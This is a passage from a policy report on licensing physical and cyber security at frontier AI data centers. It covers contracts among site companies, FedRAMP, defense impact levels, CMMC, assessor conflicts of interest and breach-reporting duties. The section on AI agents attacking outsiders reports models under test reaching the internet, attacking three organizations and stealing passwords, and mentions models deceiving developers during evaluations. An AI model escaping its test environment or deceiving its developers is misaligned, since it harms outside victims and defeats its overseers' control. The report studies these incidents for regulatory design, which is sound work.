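A lead licensee can manage the other companies' security only if its contracts let it. Those contracts should give the lead and the regulator the right to audit, including reading guards' records, testing the badge system and examining firmware. But a cloud provider with thousands of customers can't host a separate audit for each, and every auditor would learn something useful to an attacker. One shared assessment could cover routine checks, with separate inspections after an incident or a major change.

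The same duties must apply to subcontractors. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that Salute, which began its data center business with physical security services, now serves 80 percent of data center operators worldwide. Poor vetting at one such contractor could expose many competitors' sites. Each contract should require the same vetting and logging as the license and let the site bar a worker the same day.

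Investigators also need evidence from every company. Suppose the cloud provider's logs show an engineer's account copying weights from a terminal inside the building at 2 a.m. The owner's badge records show that the engineer left at 6 p.m., and the developer's records show that the engineer reported a lost security token the day before. These records suggest that someone else used the account. Contracts should require the companies to synchronize their clocks and keep logs for at least two years, and should forbid anyone to delete logs during an investigation. The provider's logs may reveal other customers' activity, so it could give the regulator the full set and the other companies only the relevant parts.

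Delays in passing on warnings can add up. If each contract allows 72 hours to report a breach, news of a break-in discovered by a guard contractor could take nine days to reach the developer through the building owner and cloud provider. A thief using a 16-megabit-per-second link could copy a terabyte in less than six days. Whoever finds a breach should alert all the companies at once, regardless of which one must notify the government.

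Existing leases could delay all of these changes. The Applied Digital lease gives CoreWeave three options to extend by five years each, so a law that covered only new leases might not apply to the building for well over a decade. The lease makes some allowance for new laws, since the landlord must obtain any permits it needs to perform its duties and CoreWeave must keep its use of the space legal. But the landlord can't change its site rules in a way that increases CoreWeave's costs. If CoreWeave ends the lease early for convenience, it must pay all the remaining base rent, so it can't put much pressure on a landlord to fix weak security by threatening to leave.

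A licensing law should therefore set a date by which existing leases must include the new terms, and let a tenant leave without that fee if the owner loses its approval. Lenders would object, because they rely on the rent to repay construction loans. The law could give them a few months to find an approved replacement for the owner before the tenant may leave. The lease already says that an acceptable new landlord cannot be a CoreWeave competitor, a sanctioned company or anyone from whom CoreWeave may not legally buy services. If the law barred licensees from renting from unapproved owners, this definition would exclude those owners too.

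## Certification by outside assessors: FedRAMP, defense impact levels and CMMC

Many companies at a licensed site will already hold a U.S. federal security certificate, and they will ask the regulator to accept it instead of inspecting them. Most will cite one of three schemes. FedRAMP certifies cloud services for federal use, and the Defense Department's impact levels add military requirements to FedRAMP's. CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, covers the department's contractors. How much a certificate should count depends on what the assessor examined, who paid the assessor, and whether the certificate covers the machines that hold the model weights.

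### FedRAMP since June 2026

Under FedRAMP, an assessor checks a cloud service once and every federal agency can reuse the results. The program published new Consolidated Rules on June 24, 2026. Companies could adopt them from July 4 and must follow them from January 1, 2027, according to FedScoop (2026). The older framework, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, stays available until June 11, 2027.

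FedRAMP now grants "certification" instead of "authorization". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the old word could be confused with an authorization to operate, which is a single agency's decision to use a service. Four classes have replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels. FedRAMP matches each class to an older category and sets the requirements for each class in its certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026). The last two columns of the table apply only to a newer route called 20x.

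| Class | Older category | FedRAMP assessment by an outside assessor | Automated checks per indicator | Record of past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | One recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two | Six months |
| D | High | Required | At least four | 18 months |

A company can enter Class A with a recent report from another scheme, such as the SOC 2 Type II audit that many commercial cloud companies already buy. It must also address a short list of FedRAMP's own rules. FedRAMP Ready, the old first step, closed to new applicants in July, but FedRAMP still accepts recently completed readiness reports for Class A (FedRAMP, 2026).

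FedRAMP states that its classes show the level of assurance a company provides, meaning how much evidence it gives agencies and how promptly. They don't rank services by security, and some companies with excellent security stop at Class A or B to keep their government prices in line with their commercial ones.

This matters for any license that borrows older wording. The AI Diffusion Rule required FedRAMP High, which meant a particular set of controls. If a regulator updated that phrase to "Class D", an operator could satisfy it through 20x, which doesn't start from the same set. Under the new rules, companies are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. A license that requires a specific control should therefore cite it by its SP 800-53 number.

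### The Rev5 and 20x routes

On the Rev5 route, a company records how it meets a list of SP 800-53 controls. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* specifies some details that NIST leaves open. For example, logins must resist phishing, and accounts must identify users who are contractors or foreign nationals. A company can apply directly to the program or with an agency sponsor, which must first sign its own authorization to operate.

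The 20x route uses key security indicators, which cover subjects such as restricting network traffic and logging changes. The company writes software that keeps checking each one. For network traffic, separate programs might compare the firewall's settings with an approved list, attempt forbidden connections, search traffic records for connections that should not exist, and look for new equipment that bypasses the firewall.

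Four checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each check misses 20 percent of faults and the misses are independent, all four will miss about one fault in 600. But if all four read the same settings file and an intruder has altered it, they will all report that nothing is wrong. A license that adopts the Class D number should also require at least one check to test the equipment directly.

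The table makes the 20x route to Class D look more certain than it is. The certification rules contain 20x requirements for Class D, but FedRAMP also describes that class as limited to agency-sponsored paths, and 20x has no sponsor. A developer that sells nothing to the government may therefore be unable to obtain Class D, the top certificate, so a license should not require it.

An application for Class B, C or D goes through these steps:

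1. The company lists its service in the FedRAMP Marketplace.
2. An assessor that FedRAMP recognizes tests the service. The assessment must be less than three months old when the company applies. If it is older, but no more than nine months old, an assessor can review only what has changed since.
3. The assessor gives the company a summary of the results, including failures and disputes, and the company puts the summary in its application. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) no longer requires a separate assessment report.
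4. The company checks that its whole application is current within the seven days before it applies. It can't delegate the application to the assessor.
5. After certification, an outside assessor or FedRAMP itself reassesses the service each year.

The time limits in the second and fourth steps would suit an AI license, because clusters change quickly. The third step would not suit one, because a company that controls the only copy of a bad result has a reason to soften or delay it. A licensing agency should receive the assessor's findings directly and at the same time as the operator.

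### Defense impact levels

The Defense Department starts from a FedRAMP baseline and adds its own controls and stricter settings, a package it calls FedRAMP+. DISA then decides whether to grant a provisional authorization, which allows a cloud company to host defense work. The impact levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them.

| Level | Data | Separation from other customers |
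|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control | Software separation |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | Software separation |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Separate hardware from customers outside the federal government |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Equipment dedicated to classified work, on the department's Secret network |

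The scheme stops at Secret because DISA's guide leaves more sensitive missions to other Defense Department policies. Much of the information above Secret also falls under the intelligence agencies' rules, including SCIF accreditation. An AI regulator who wants protection above IL6 therefore has no higher impact level to cite. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on IL6, so they will have to write all the requirements above it themselves.

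A commercial developer can rarely use these certificates for its own training. An IL5 environment excludes customers outside government, and IL6 requires classified work. A cloud provider might run an IL6 hall in one building and rent the next building to an AI developer. The certificate shows the provider knows how to run a well-separated site, but it doesn't cover the developer's machines.

Even inside the certified boundary, an assessment can miss an important fact if the provider's description of a control is accurate but incomplete. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain defense cloud systems at IL4 and IL5. Americans called digital escorts entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to recognize harmful ones. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft gave DISA mentioned escorts but not China. Microsoft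 stopped using engineers in China for this work after the first report. No theft came to light.

DISA's guide dates from January 30, 2025, and DISA revises it periodically. A license that refers to an impact level should name the edition, and the regulator should decide separately whether to adopt each revision.

### CMMC

CMMC applies to companies that handle the Defense Department's unclassified information on their own systems. It has three levels:

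- Level 1 contains 15 basic requirements for ordinary contract information. The company assesses itself every year.
- Level 2 contains the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, for controlled unclassified information. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an authorized assessment company, in either case every three years.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements against more capable attackers. Government assessors check them every three years.

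At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The department is adding these requirements to contracts in four phases. The first relied mostly on self-assessment. The second, which began on November 10, 2026 under the department's schedule, makes outside certification at Level 2 a condition of many new contracts. The third adds Level 3 in November 2027, and the fourth brings in the full program a year later.

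Assessors may be scarce. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. Certificates last three years, so this means about 25,500 assessments a year. A hundred assessment companies would each have to finish 255 a year, or about one every working day. There are far fewer frontier AI sites, so licensing them would not create the same queue, but there would be a shortage of assessors who understand accelerators, which more ordinary assessors would not fix.

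CMMC fits a training cluster poorly for three reasons. First, SP 800-171 protects confidentiality, so a contractor can satisfy it and still be badly prepared for sabotage or an outage. Second, the assessment covers only systems that handle the department's information or protect those systems, and a cluster that trains commercial models may hold none of that information. Third, a company can receive conditional Level 2 status with 80 percent of the possible points if it fixes the remaining faults, which must mostly be minor, within 180 days. That allowance is a reasonable way to bring thousands of small manufacturers into a program, but at an AI site, six months is long enough for a thief to steal a model through an unfixed fault.

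CMMC is more useful for the companies that serve the cluster. A builder holds the drawings of the walls and alarms, and a maintenance company holds repair schedules and badge lists. CMMC is meant to protect confidential documents of this kind, and a license could require Level 2 of contractors that keep them.

### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI that contractors develop or host for it. The framework must cover physical and digital security, including risks from staff, supply-chain tampering and model theft. It must build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible.

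The act required a progress report by June 16, 2026. That deadline did not apply to the framework itself, so a company could not have used that date to plan a building.

Using CMMC as the foundation would give the department a working system of assessors, certificates and yearly affirmations, but it could also carry over CMMC's narrow purpose. If the department added a few AI requirements to CMMC's 110, assessors trained to check how offices handle documents would be judging accelerator firmware and limits on outgoing data. The department would do better to keep the administrative system and write separate technical requirements, with separately qualified assessors, for any site that holds frontier weights.

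### What the baselines miss in a training cluster

FedRAMP's Rev5 route and CMMC both rest on documents that the Foundation for American Innovation examined in its February 2026 gap analysis. The foundation compared SP 800-53, SP 800-171, SOC 2, the international standard ISO 27001 and several other texts with a training site that has one owner and one tenant. It found that the standards work in the settings they were written for and that many of their controls remain essential in an AI data center. But it also found that they were designed for a different kind of network and don't identify some of the things that most need protection.

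An ordinary assessor, for example, treats a checkpoint as a backup file and usually asks whether backups exist and whether staff can restore them. An operator could pass such an assessment by keeping many reliable copies, even though each copy makes theft easier. The foundation recommends treating systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged.

The standards also assume that security equipment can sit between machines and inspect their traffic, which doesn't work inside an accelerator network. The third gap is the management network, which the foundation would give the highest protection an operator applies anywhere.

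The last major gap is in responding to and recovering from attacks. The standards have no common terms for a stolen weight file, an altered checkpoint or a poisoned training run, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same response plan covers these incidents. Recovery is also harder than in an office because expensive chips sit idle during the investigation.

Some of these gaps come more from missing definitions than from missing controls. SP 800-53 already has a control that requires an organization to record where specified information is and who can access it. If a license specified weights and checkpoints as that information, an assessor could use the existing control. A definition would not create an inspection point inside an accelerator network, however, so the operator still has to monitor that network's outer connections.

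The analysis compares texts, so it can't show how well any real site is protected. An operator may do much more than its certificate requires. But a regulator who sees only the certificate has no way to know that, which is why the foundation wants an overlay. It would start from NIST's high-impact baseline and document each place where a training cluster needs something different. A compute license could do the same:

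| Subject | What an ordinary certificate usually shows | What a license should add |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Backups exist and staff can restore them | A count of copies, with limits on who can read or move each one |
| Internal traffic | Firewalls divide the network | Tests at every link between the accelerator network and other systems |
| Management network | Administrators log in securely | An attempt to spread from one controller to the rest |
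| Outgoing data | Rules block forbidden destinations | A timed attempt to remove a dummy weight file |
| Incident plans | A plan exists and staff practice it | Exercises for stolen weights and a corrupted training run |

### Self-certification

Self-assessment is the cheapest option, but it can be unreliable. In 2021 the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 for compliance with SP 800-171. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, after receiving a federal subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle the case.

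Two months later, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had not applied required security controls. In September the research arm of Georgia Tech agreed to pay $875,000 over allegations that included a false score. Whistleblowers started all three cases by suing under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

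These cases show that a wrong score can stand for years until someone inside the company objects. They don't show how often contractors exaggerate, because the companies are not a random sample. The False Claims Act also leaves a gap for AI sites, because it depends on a claim for government money and a developer with only private customers makes no such claim. Lying to a federal agency is still a crime, but prosecutors must prove intent, and the criminal law gives whistleblowers no share of a fine. A licensing law should create its own civil penalty for false security reports and reward the people who reveal them.

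### Assessors whom the operator pays

An outside assessor at least has a reputation separate from the operator's, but the operator chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. The best evidence about this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the arrangement for a random group of these factories. Auditors in this group were assigned to factories at random and were paid a fixed fee from a common pool, and other staff rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

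Smoke is easier to recheck than network security, so the same reform might work less well at an AI site. Still, a licensing agency could copy most of it. Operators would pay into a pool, the agency would choose the assessor, and a second team would repeat a random part of the assessment.

American schemes have weaker safeguards. A CMMC assessor may not certify a company it recently helped prepare. FedRAMP assessors must declare foreign ownership, control or influence, and lose eligibility after two revocations, according to ExecutiveGov's *A2LA Updates Requirements for FedRAMP Recognized 3rd Party Assessors*. These rules address some conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its assessor. On FedRAMP's older agency route, the officials who approve a service mostly rely on that assessor to oversee the assessment for them, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

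Supervision of the assessors has also been uneven. In January 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorizing CMMC assessment companies. Even honest, qualified assessors can be deceived. In December 2025 federal prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding security faults in a cloud platform from outside assessors, partly by telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true condition during tests. If the allegations are true, unannounced tests and direct access to the equipment would have been a better defense than a more independent assessor, who might have been fooled too.

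Roll Call (2026) describes a House draft bill from June that would require large frontier developers to hire an Independent Verification Organization, a private assessor licensed through a NIST center. The assessor would check twice a year whether the developer meets the bill's safety requirements, including how it protects unreleased weights. Licensing would let the government remove bad assessors. Developers would still hire and presumably pay their own, so the draft would be stronger if the center assigned the assessors.

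### Government accreditors and resident examiners

Government assessors don't depend on the operator for work, and cleared ones can read the classified threat description. They already assess CMMC Level 3 and accredit SCIFs. But they visit only periodically. An agency with a small staff may come every few years, while the operator changes its network every week.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a congressional proposal from November 2026, would embed teams of federal examiners at the companies that develop the most advanced models. It takes the idea from the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and also cites the Defense Department's practice of stationing staff inside weapons factories. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models while the company builds them, and would test whether its safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from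 theft and misuse. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies would first have six months to define hazard levels.

To compare these arrangements, suppose an engineer raises a site's cap on outgoing data from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit a second to move a large file, then forgets to lower it again. At the higher speed, a thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours.

| Who checks | When they would probably notice |
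|---|---|
| The operator, in a yearly declaration | Up to a year later, if whoever signs it tests the cap |
| A private assessor who visits yearly | Six months later on average |
| A government accreditor who visits every three years | 18 months later on average |
| A resident examiner who reviews changes weekly | Within a week |
| Software that tests the cap every minute | Within a minute or two |

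Only the software is fast enough to stop the thief. A resident examiner would be better at noticing that the software doesn't test a newly installed link, or that engineers keep raising the cap because the approved route is too slow. An examiner also hears complaints and sees shortcuts that never appear in an application.

Having examiners on site is not enough, though. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not fully recognized the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. An AI examiner should therefore be able to halt exports of weights for a day or two without waiting for headquarters. The operator could appeal quickly, because a mistaken order might interrupt a valuable training run.

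Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to see its problems as the company does. Rotating them every few years reduces that risk but loses some of their knowledge of the site. Examiners would be valuable targets for foreign spies, since they could see several developers' secrets over a career. They need the same vetting and two-person rules as the operator's own privileged staff, and should not carry copies of what they inspect.

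The proposal puts examiners at AI developers, but at a site like Abilene they would need equal authority over Oracle's servers and Crusoe's guards. Resident teams make sense for the few campuses that train the most capable models. Elsewhere, automated reports and assessors the agency selects should be enough. Government specialists should join the first inspection and any test of defenses against a state-level attacker.

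### What an existing certificate should count for

Federal agencies already treat a FedRAMP certificate as evidence for their own authorization decisions. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, requires an agency to make its own decision before using a service and to base that decision on the existing certification package. A licensing agency should do the same. Repeating every check of passwords and access logs would take skilled assessors away from the accelerators and exits, where they are needed.

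The first step is to establish the certificate's boundary, meaning which systems it covers. A developer might hold Class D for a chatbot it sells to federal agencies but train its next model in another building that no FedRAMP assessor has entered. The certificate should not count as evidence of security in that building, even though the company's name is on it.

| Certificate | What it should count for | What it should not replace |
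|---|---|---|
| Any self-assessment | Nothing | Any inspection |
| FedRAMP Class A | A useful background document | Any inspection |
| FedRAMP Class B or C | Individual controls that match the license's wording | Anything required only at the high baseline |
| FedRAMP Class D, Rev5 route | Most ordinary controls on accounts, logs, software updates and recovery | Tests of weights, accelerators, firmware and the management network |
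| FedRAMP Class D, 20x route | The same, where the automated checks cover the license's requirements | The same tests |
| IL5 or IL6 | The same, plus separation from other customers | The same tests, and any inspection of neighboring commercial halls |
| CMMC Level 2 or 3, outside assessor | A contractor's handling of plans and other confidential documents | Any inspection of the cluster |

Credit should also depend on the date of the assessment. FedRAMP's three-month limit suits a first license. After that, a yearly assessment could support renewal if the operator reports major changes as they happen. A three-year CMMC certificate would need a new check of anything the contractor had changed.

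The agency should then repeat a sample of the assessor's tests. Suppose a license accepts 180 ordinary controls because of an existing certificate, and inspectors choose 20 at random to test themselves. If 18 of the 180 are faulty, the inspectors have about an 89 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. If only one is faulty, they will probably miss it, so every sample should include the most important controls. When a control fails the test, the agency should find out whether it broke recently or the original assessor overlooked the fault. If the assessor overlooked it, the agency should recheck every site that relied on that assessor.

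A company can also give up a certificate voluntarily. FedRAMP recommends that companies give agencies 120 days' notice before downgrading or canceling a certificate, and a license should require the same notice to the regulator. Inspectors would then have four months to test the controls they had accepted because of the certificate, while the site keeps running.

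## Notifying the government of security breaches

Between inspections, a licensing agency depends largely on the operator to tell it about a breach. An early report lets the agency warn other sites that use the same equipment, send investigators before evidence disappears, and ask intelligence agencies whether they have seen the same attacker elsewhere. Few of the many reporting duties already in American law would require an operator to report that someone may have copied a model.

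### The parts of a notification duty

Whoever drafts the duty has to settle six things:

- the trigger, meaning which events count
- the moment the clock starts
- the deadline
- who receives the report
- what the report must contain
- how the law protects the report and the company that files it

The event that starts the clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. Suppose an engineer notices strange traffic on a Monday morning. By Thursday investigators think a theft probably took place, and three weeks later managers formally declare a breach. A 72-hour deadline would end on Thursday if it ran from discovery and on Sunday if it ran from reasonable belief. If it ran from the formal declaration, the government might hear nothing for almost four weeks.

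The operator should not set the threshold for reporting a breach. Under the former chemical-plant program, each facility's own response plan defined a "significant" cyber incident, according to a catalog of federal reporting rules by the R Street Institute (2022). An operator with that freedom can set the threshold so high that it seldom has to report anything.

### Existing duties

The broadest American law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). As the law firm Alston & Bird explains, Congress set the deadlines in the statute but left most of the detail to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect,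 only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The table also includes the EU's AI Act and NIS2, its cybersecurity directive for important industries.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
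| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests; limits on use in court and enforcement | Critical-infrastructure organizations that the final rule covers |
| Defense contractor rule | Cyber incident affecting defense information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | The department must guard the contractor's confidential information | Contractors and subcontractors |
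| Nuclear rule, 10 CFR 73.77 | Attack that did harm, could have done harm or involved an insider; signs of planning | One, four or eight hours | NRC | Secure channels for sensitive details | Reactor licensees |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | National authority or response team | Reporting alone does not increase liability | Larger data center and cloud companies, among others |
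| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights that causes death or injury; other listed harms | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | Frontier developers |
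| New York RAISE Act | Almost the same | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | Frontier developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Almost the same | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The same | Frontier developers |

Of these laws, only NIS2 already covers ordinary commercial data centers as such. CIRCIA will probably cover the large cloud providers, but many commenters asked CISA to narrow its proposal. The defense rule applies only where defense information is involved, and FedRAMP's incident rules apply only to certified services, so neither covers a purely commercial training cluster.

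The AI Act and the state laws bind developers. New York's law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (New York State Senate, 2026). At a site like Abilene, that would be OpenAI. Oracle and Crusoe would have no duty to report, even if one of their employees discovered a break-in. That employee could still report it, because under the New York and Illinois laws, members of the public can also submit reports.

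The state laws require little information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. An agency that has to stop a theft also needs to know whether data is still leaving, which model is at risk and which other sites use the same equipment.

### Weight theft without an injury

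All three state laws count unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's original version had no such limit and listed unauthorized access among the events that a developer must report within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul signed the narrower version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

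Suppose a foreign agency copies a model in March and uses it in November for a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies. Even if the developer discovered the theft in April, these laws would not require it to report anything until it learned of the death and connected the death to the stolen model. By then the government would have lost seven months in which it could have prepared hospitals for the attack.

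The laws' other reporting triggers would rarely cover the breaches that this leaves out. One requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain acts by a model. New York's law doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares toward the $1 billion.

Requiring reports only when someone is injured keeps out trivial ones, such as a report about an engineer who opened the wrong folder, but a rule can exclude those without requiring an injury. For example, the voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, though that is still slow for a theft that might take hours.

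### Events that an AI license should name

The nuclear rule is a better model for timing. Under eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*, a plant has one hour to report an attack that harmed a safety or security function. It has four hours if the attack could have done so, or if the suspect is someone with authorized access. It has eight hours to report signs that someone is gathering intelligence for an attack. The plant gives the first notice by telephone and follows up on the more serious events with a written report within 60 days.

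An AI license could adapt those tiers.

| Event | When the duty applies | First call due |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected copying of weights | Staff cannot match outgoing data to an approved transfer within 20 minutes | One hour |
| AI agent outside its test | A model enters any outside system without permission | One hour |
| Altered checkpoint | A file no longer matches its recorded fingerprint, and a hardware fault does not explain it | Four hours |
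| Sabotage of a training run | Staff find an unauthorized change to code, data or machine settings | Four hours |
| Tampered hardware on arrival | Inspectors find an added part, unknown firmware or a false identity | Four hours |
| Near miss | An attacker got past one protection, and one more failure would have exposed the weights | Four hours |
| Scouting | Someone photographs the defenses or offers a technician money for access | Eight hours |

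Ordinary breach-notification rules don't cover tampered hardware if nobody has broken into a network yet. The altered boards may still be in their boxes, but other buyers may have installed boards from the same batch. The operator should call the agency before the supplier, since a dishonest supplier could destroy evidence.

Sabotage is harder to define because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, such as faulty chips. If operators had to report every unexplained drop in a model's performance, they would file many useless reports. Nuclear plants must record weaknesses in their cybersecurity programs internally within 24 hours, and an AI site could do the same with unexplained training faults. Inspectors could then check those records for patterns that the operator's staff had missed.

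Attackers probe every large network constantly, so the definition of a near miss should also require that the attacker got past at least one protection. This excludes a scan that the outer firewall blocked. The NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* gives plants a method for classifying events, and an AI agency should publish a similar guide with worked examples.

### When an AI agent attacks outsiders

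Most reporting laws assume that the company filing the report is the victim. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the source of attacks. The attack from OpenAI was the Hugging Face break-in. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing reached the internet and attacked three organizations.

*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies disclosed the incidents, but that the EU's AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organizations in the EU. It was still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg reported formal investigations could open that month or in January.

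The AI Act may not cover these two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers dispute how far the Act extends (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The state laws probably would not have covered them either. They require a report when a model deceives its developer, but not when the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The reporting triggers for loss of control and catastrophic harm require injury or enormous damage. An agent that steals passwords from three companies during a test may meet none of these conditions.

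A license should define a reportable event by what the model did, regardless of why the developer was running it. The developer would also have to warn the victims directly when it notifies the agency, and give them the times, network addresses and accounts involved, so they can find any access the agent left behind before someone else uses it. The developer's first count may be too low, as OpenAI's was, so the license must also require prompt corrections.

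Developers might respond by running fewer dangerous tests, and everyone would then know less about what models can do. The agency can reduce that incentive by treating an escape as a reason to fix the test environment and reserving heavy penalties for carelessness or concealment.

### Twenty-four gigabytes at two in the morning

A hypothetical site has a building owner, a cloud provider that runs the cluster and holds the lead license, and a developer. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, monitoring software detects data leaving on a maintenance link that should be idle. The transfer began an hour earlier and is running at 40 megabits a second, or 18 gigabytes an hour.

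| Time since the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | The provider's engineer finds no approved transfer, cuts the link and alerts the owner and developer together. About 24 gigabytes have left. The one-hour clock starts. |
| 1 hour | The provider telephones the agency for all three companies. It gives the time, rate and link, and says that the flow has stopped and the contents are unknown. |
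| 3 hours | The developer confirms that none of its staff ordered an export. The owner's badge records show a cooling contractor in the cable room at midnight. |
| 4 hours | The agency asks other sites that use the same contractor to check their maintenance links, without naming the site. |
| 9 hours | The developer finds that a server was compressing a checkpoint. The provider calls again to change "suspected" to "confirmed". |
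| 24 hours | The three companies send a joint written summary, marking any point on which they disagree. |
| 60 days | They send a full report on the cause and the repairs. |

If the compressed model is 250 gigabytes, the thief has about a tenth of it. If nobody had cut the link, the thief would have had the whole file within 14 hours of starting. A company that used the full 72 hours CIRCIA allows could then report the theft more than two days after it was complete. The state laws would not require a report, because nobody was hurt.

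The nine-hour entry could also have recorded a false alarm. If the developer had traced the traffic to a misconfigured backup, the provider would have withdrawn the report by telephone and explained why, as the nuclear rule allows.

The provider calls the agency because one informed caller is quicker than three partly informed ones. But each company should keep the right to call the agency itself, because otherwise a provider worried about its reputation could persuade the others to wait.

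### False alarms

Short deadlines will produce calls about harmless events. Commenters on CIRCIA feared a flood of low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a Wiley Rein alert. This was a serious concern because CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organizations.

If a facility license covered 20 sites and each made three calls a week, the agency would receive about 3,100 calls a year, or eight or nine a day. A small team could handle that around the clock. The larger danger is that the team gets used to false alarms and responds slowly to a real breach. The agency could track how many calls each site withdraws and help the sites that withdraw the most tune their monitoring, but it should not fine anyone for a false alarm reported in good faith.

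### Leaks of the reports

An attacker who obtains a breach report can learn which weaknesses remain unfixed. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemptions don't protect the reports from hackers. In January 2024, intruders broke into an online tool that CISA used to store chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data.

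The risk of a leak grows with each government body that receives a report. California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The best way to protect sensitive information when reporting a breach is to send less of it. The first call needs only enough detail to start a response. Network diagrams and test results can stay at the site, where cleared officials can read them. Nuclear plants must use secure channels for classified details, and if those channels fail, the plants report what they can without revealing secrets. An AI site should also avoid using its ordinary email to report a breach, because an intruder may be reading it.

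Keeping incident reports secret also prevents other operators and the public from learning from them. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on January 1, 2027 (California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York and Illinois require anonymized totals. Because there are few frontier developers, readers might guess which company an anonymous entry describes, so an agency may have to delay publishing some details until the operator has fixed the weakness.

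### Fear of liability

A company's lawyers may advise silence until they know who was at fault, because customers and shareholders could use an early admission against it in court. To reduce this risk, CIRCIA keeps reports out of evidence and restricts regulators' use of them. Under New York's law, a developer that reports an incident can still argue that someone else caused the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) presents this as a way to soften the threat of liability.

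Giving full immunity to operators that report breaches would go too far, because a careless operator could file a report within the hour and escape the consequences of ignoring its own alarms for months. A license should instead prohibit anyone from using the report itself as evidence of negligence. The agency could still inspect the site, order repairs and penalize failures that it proved independently.

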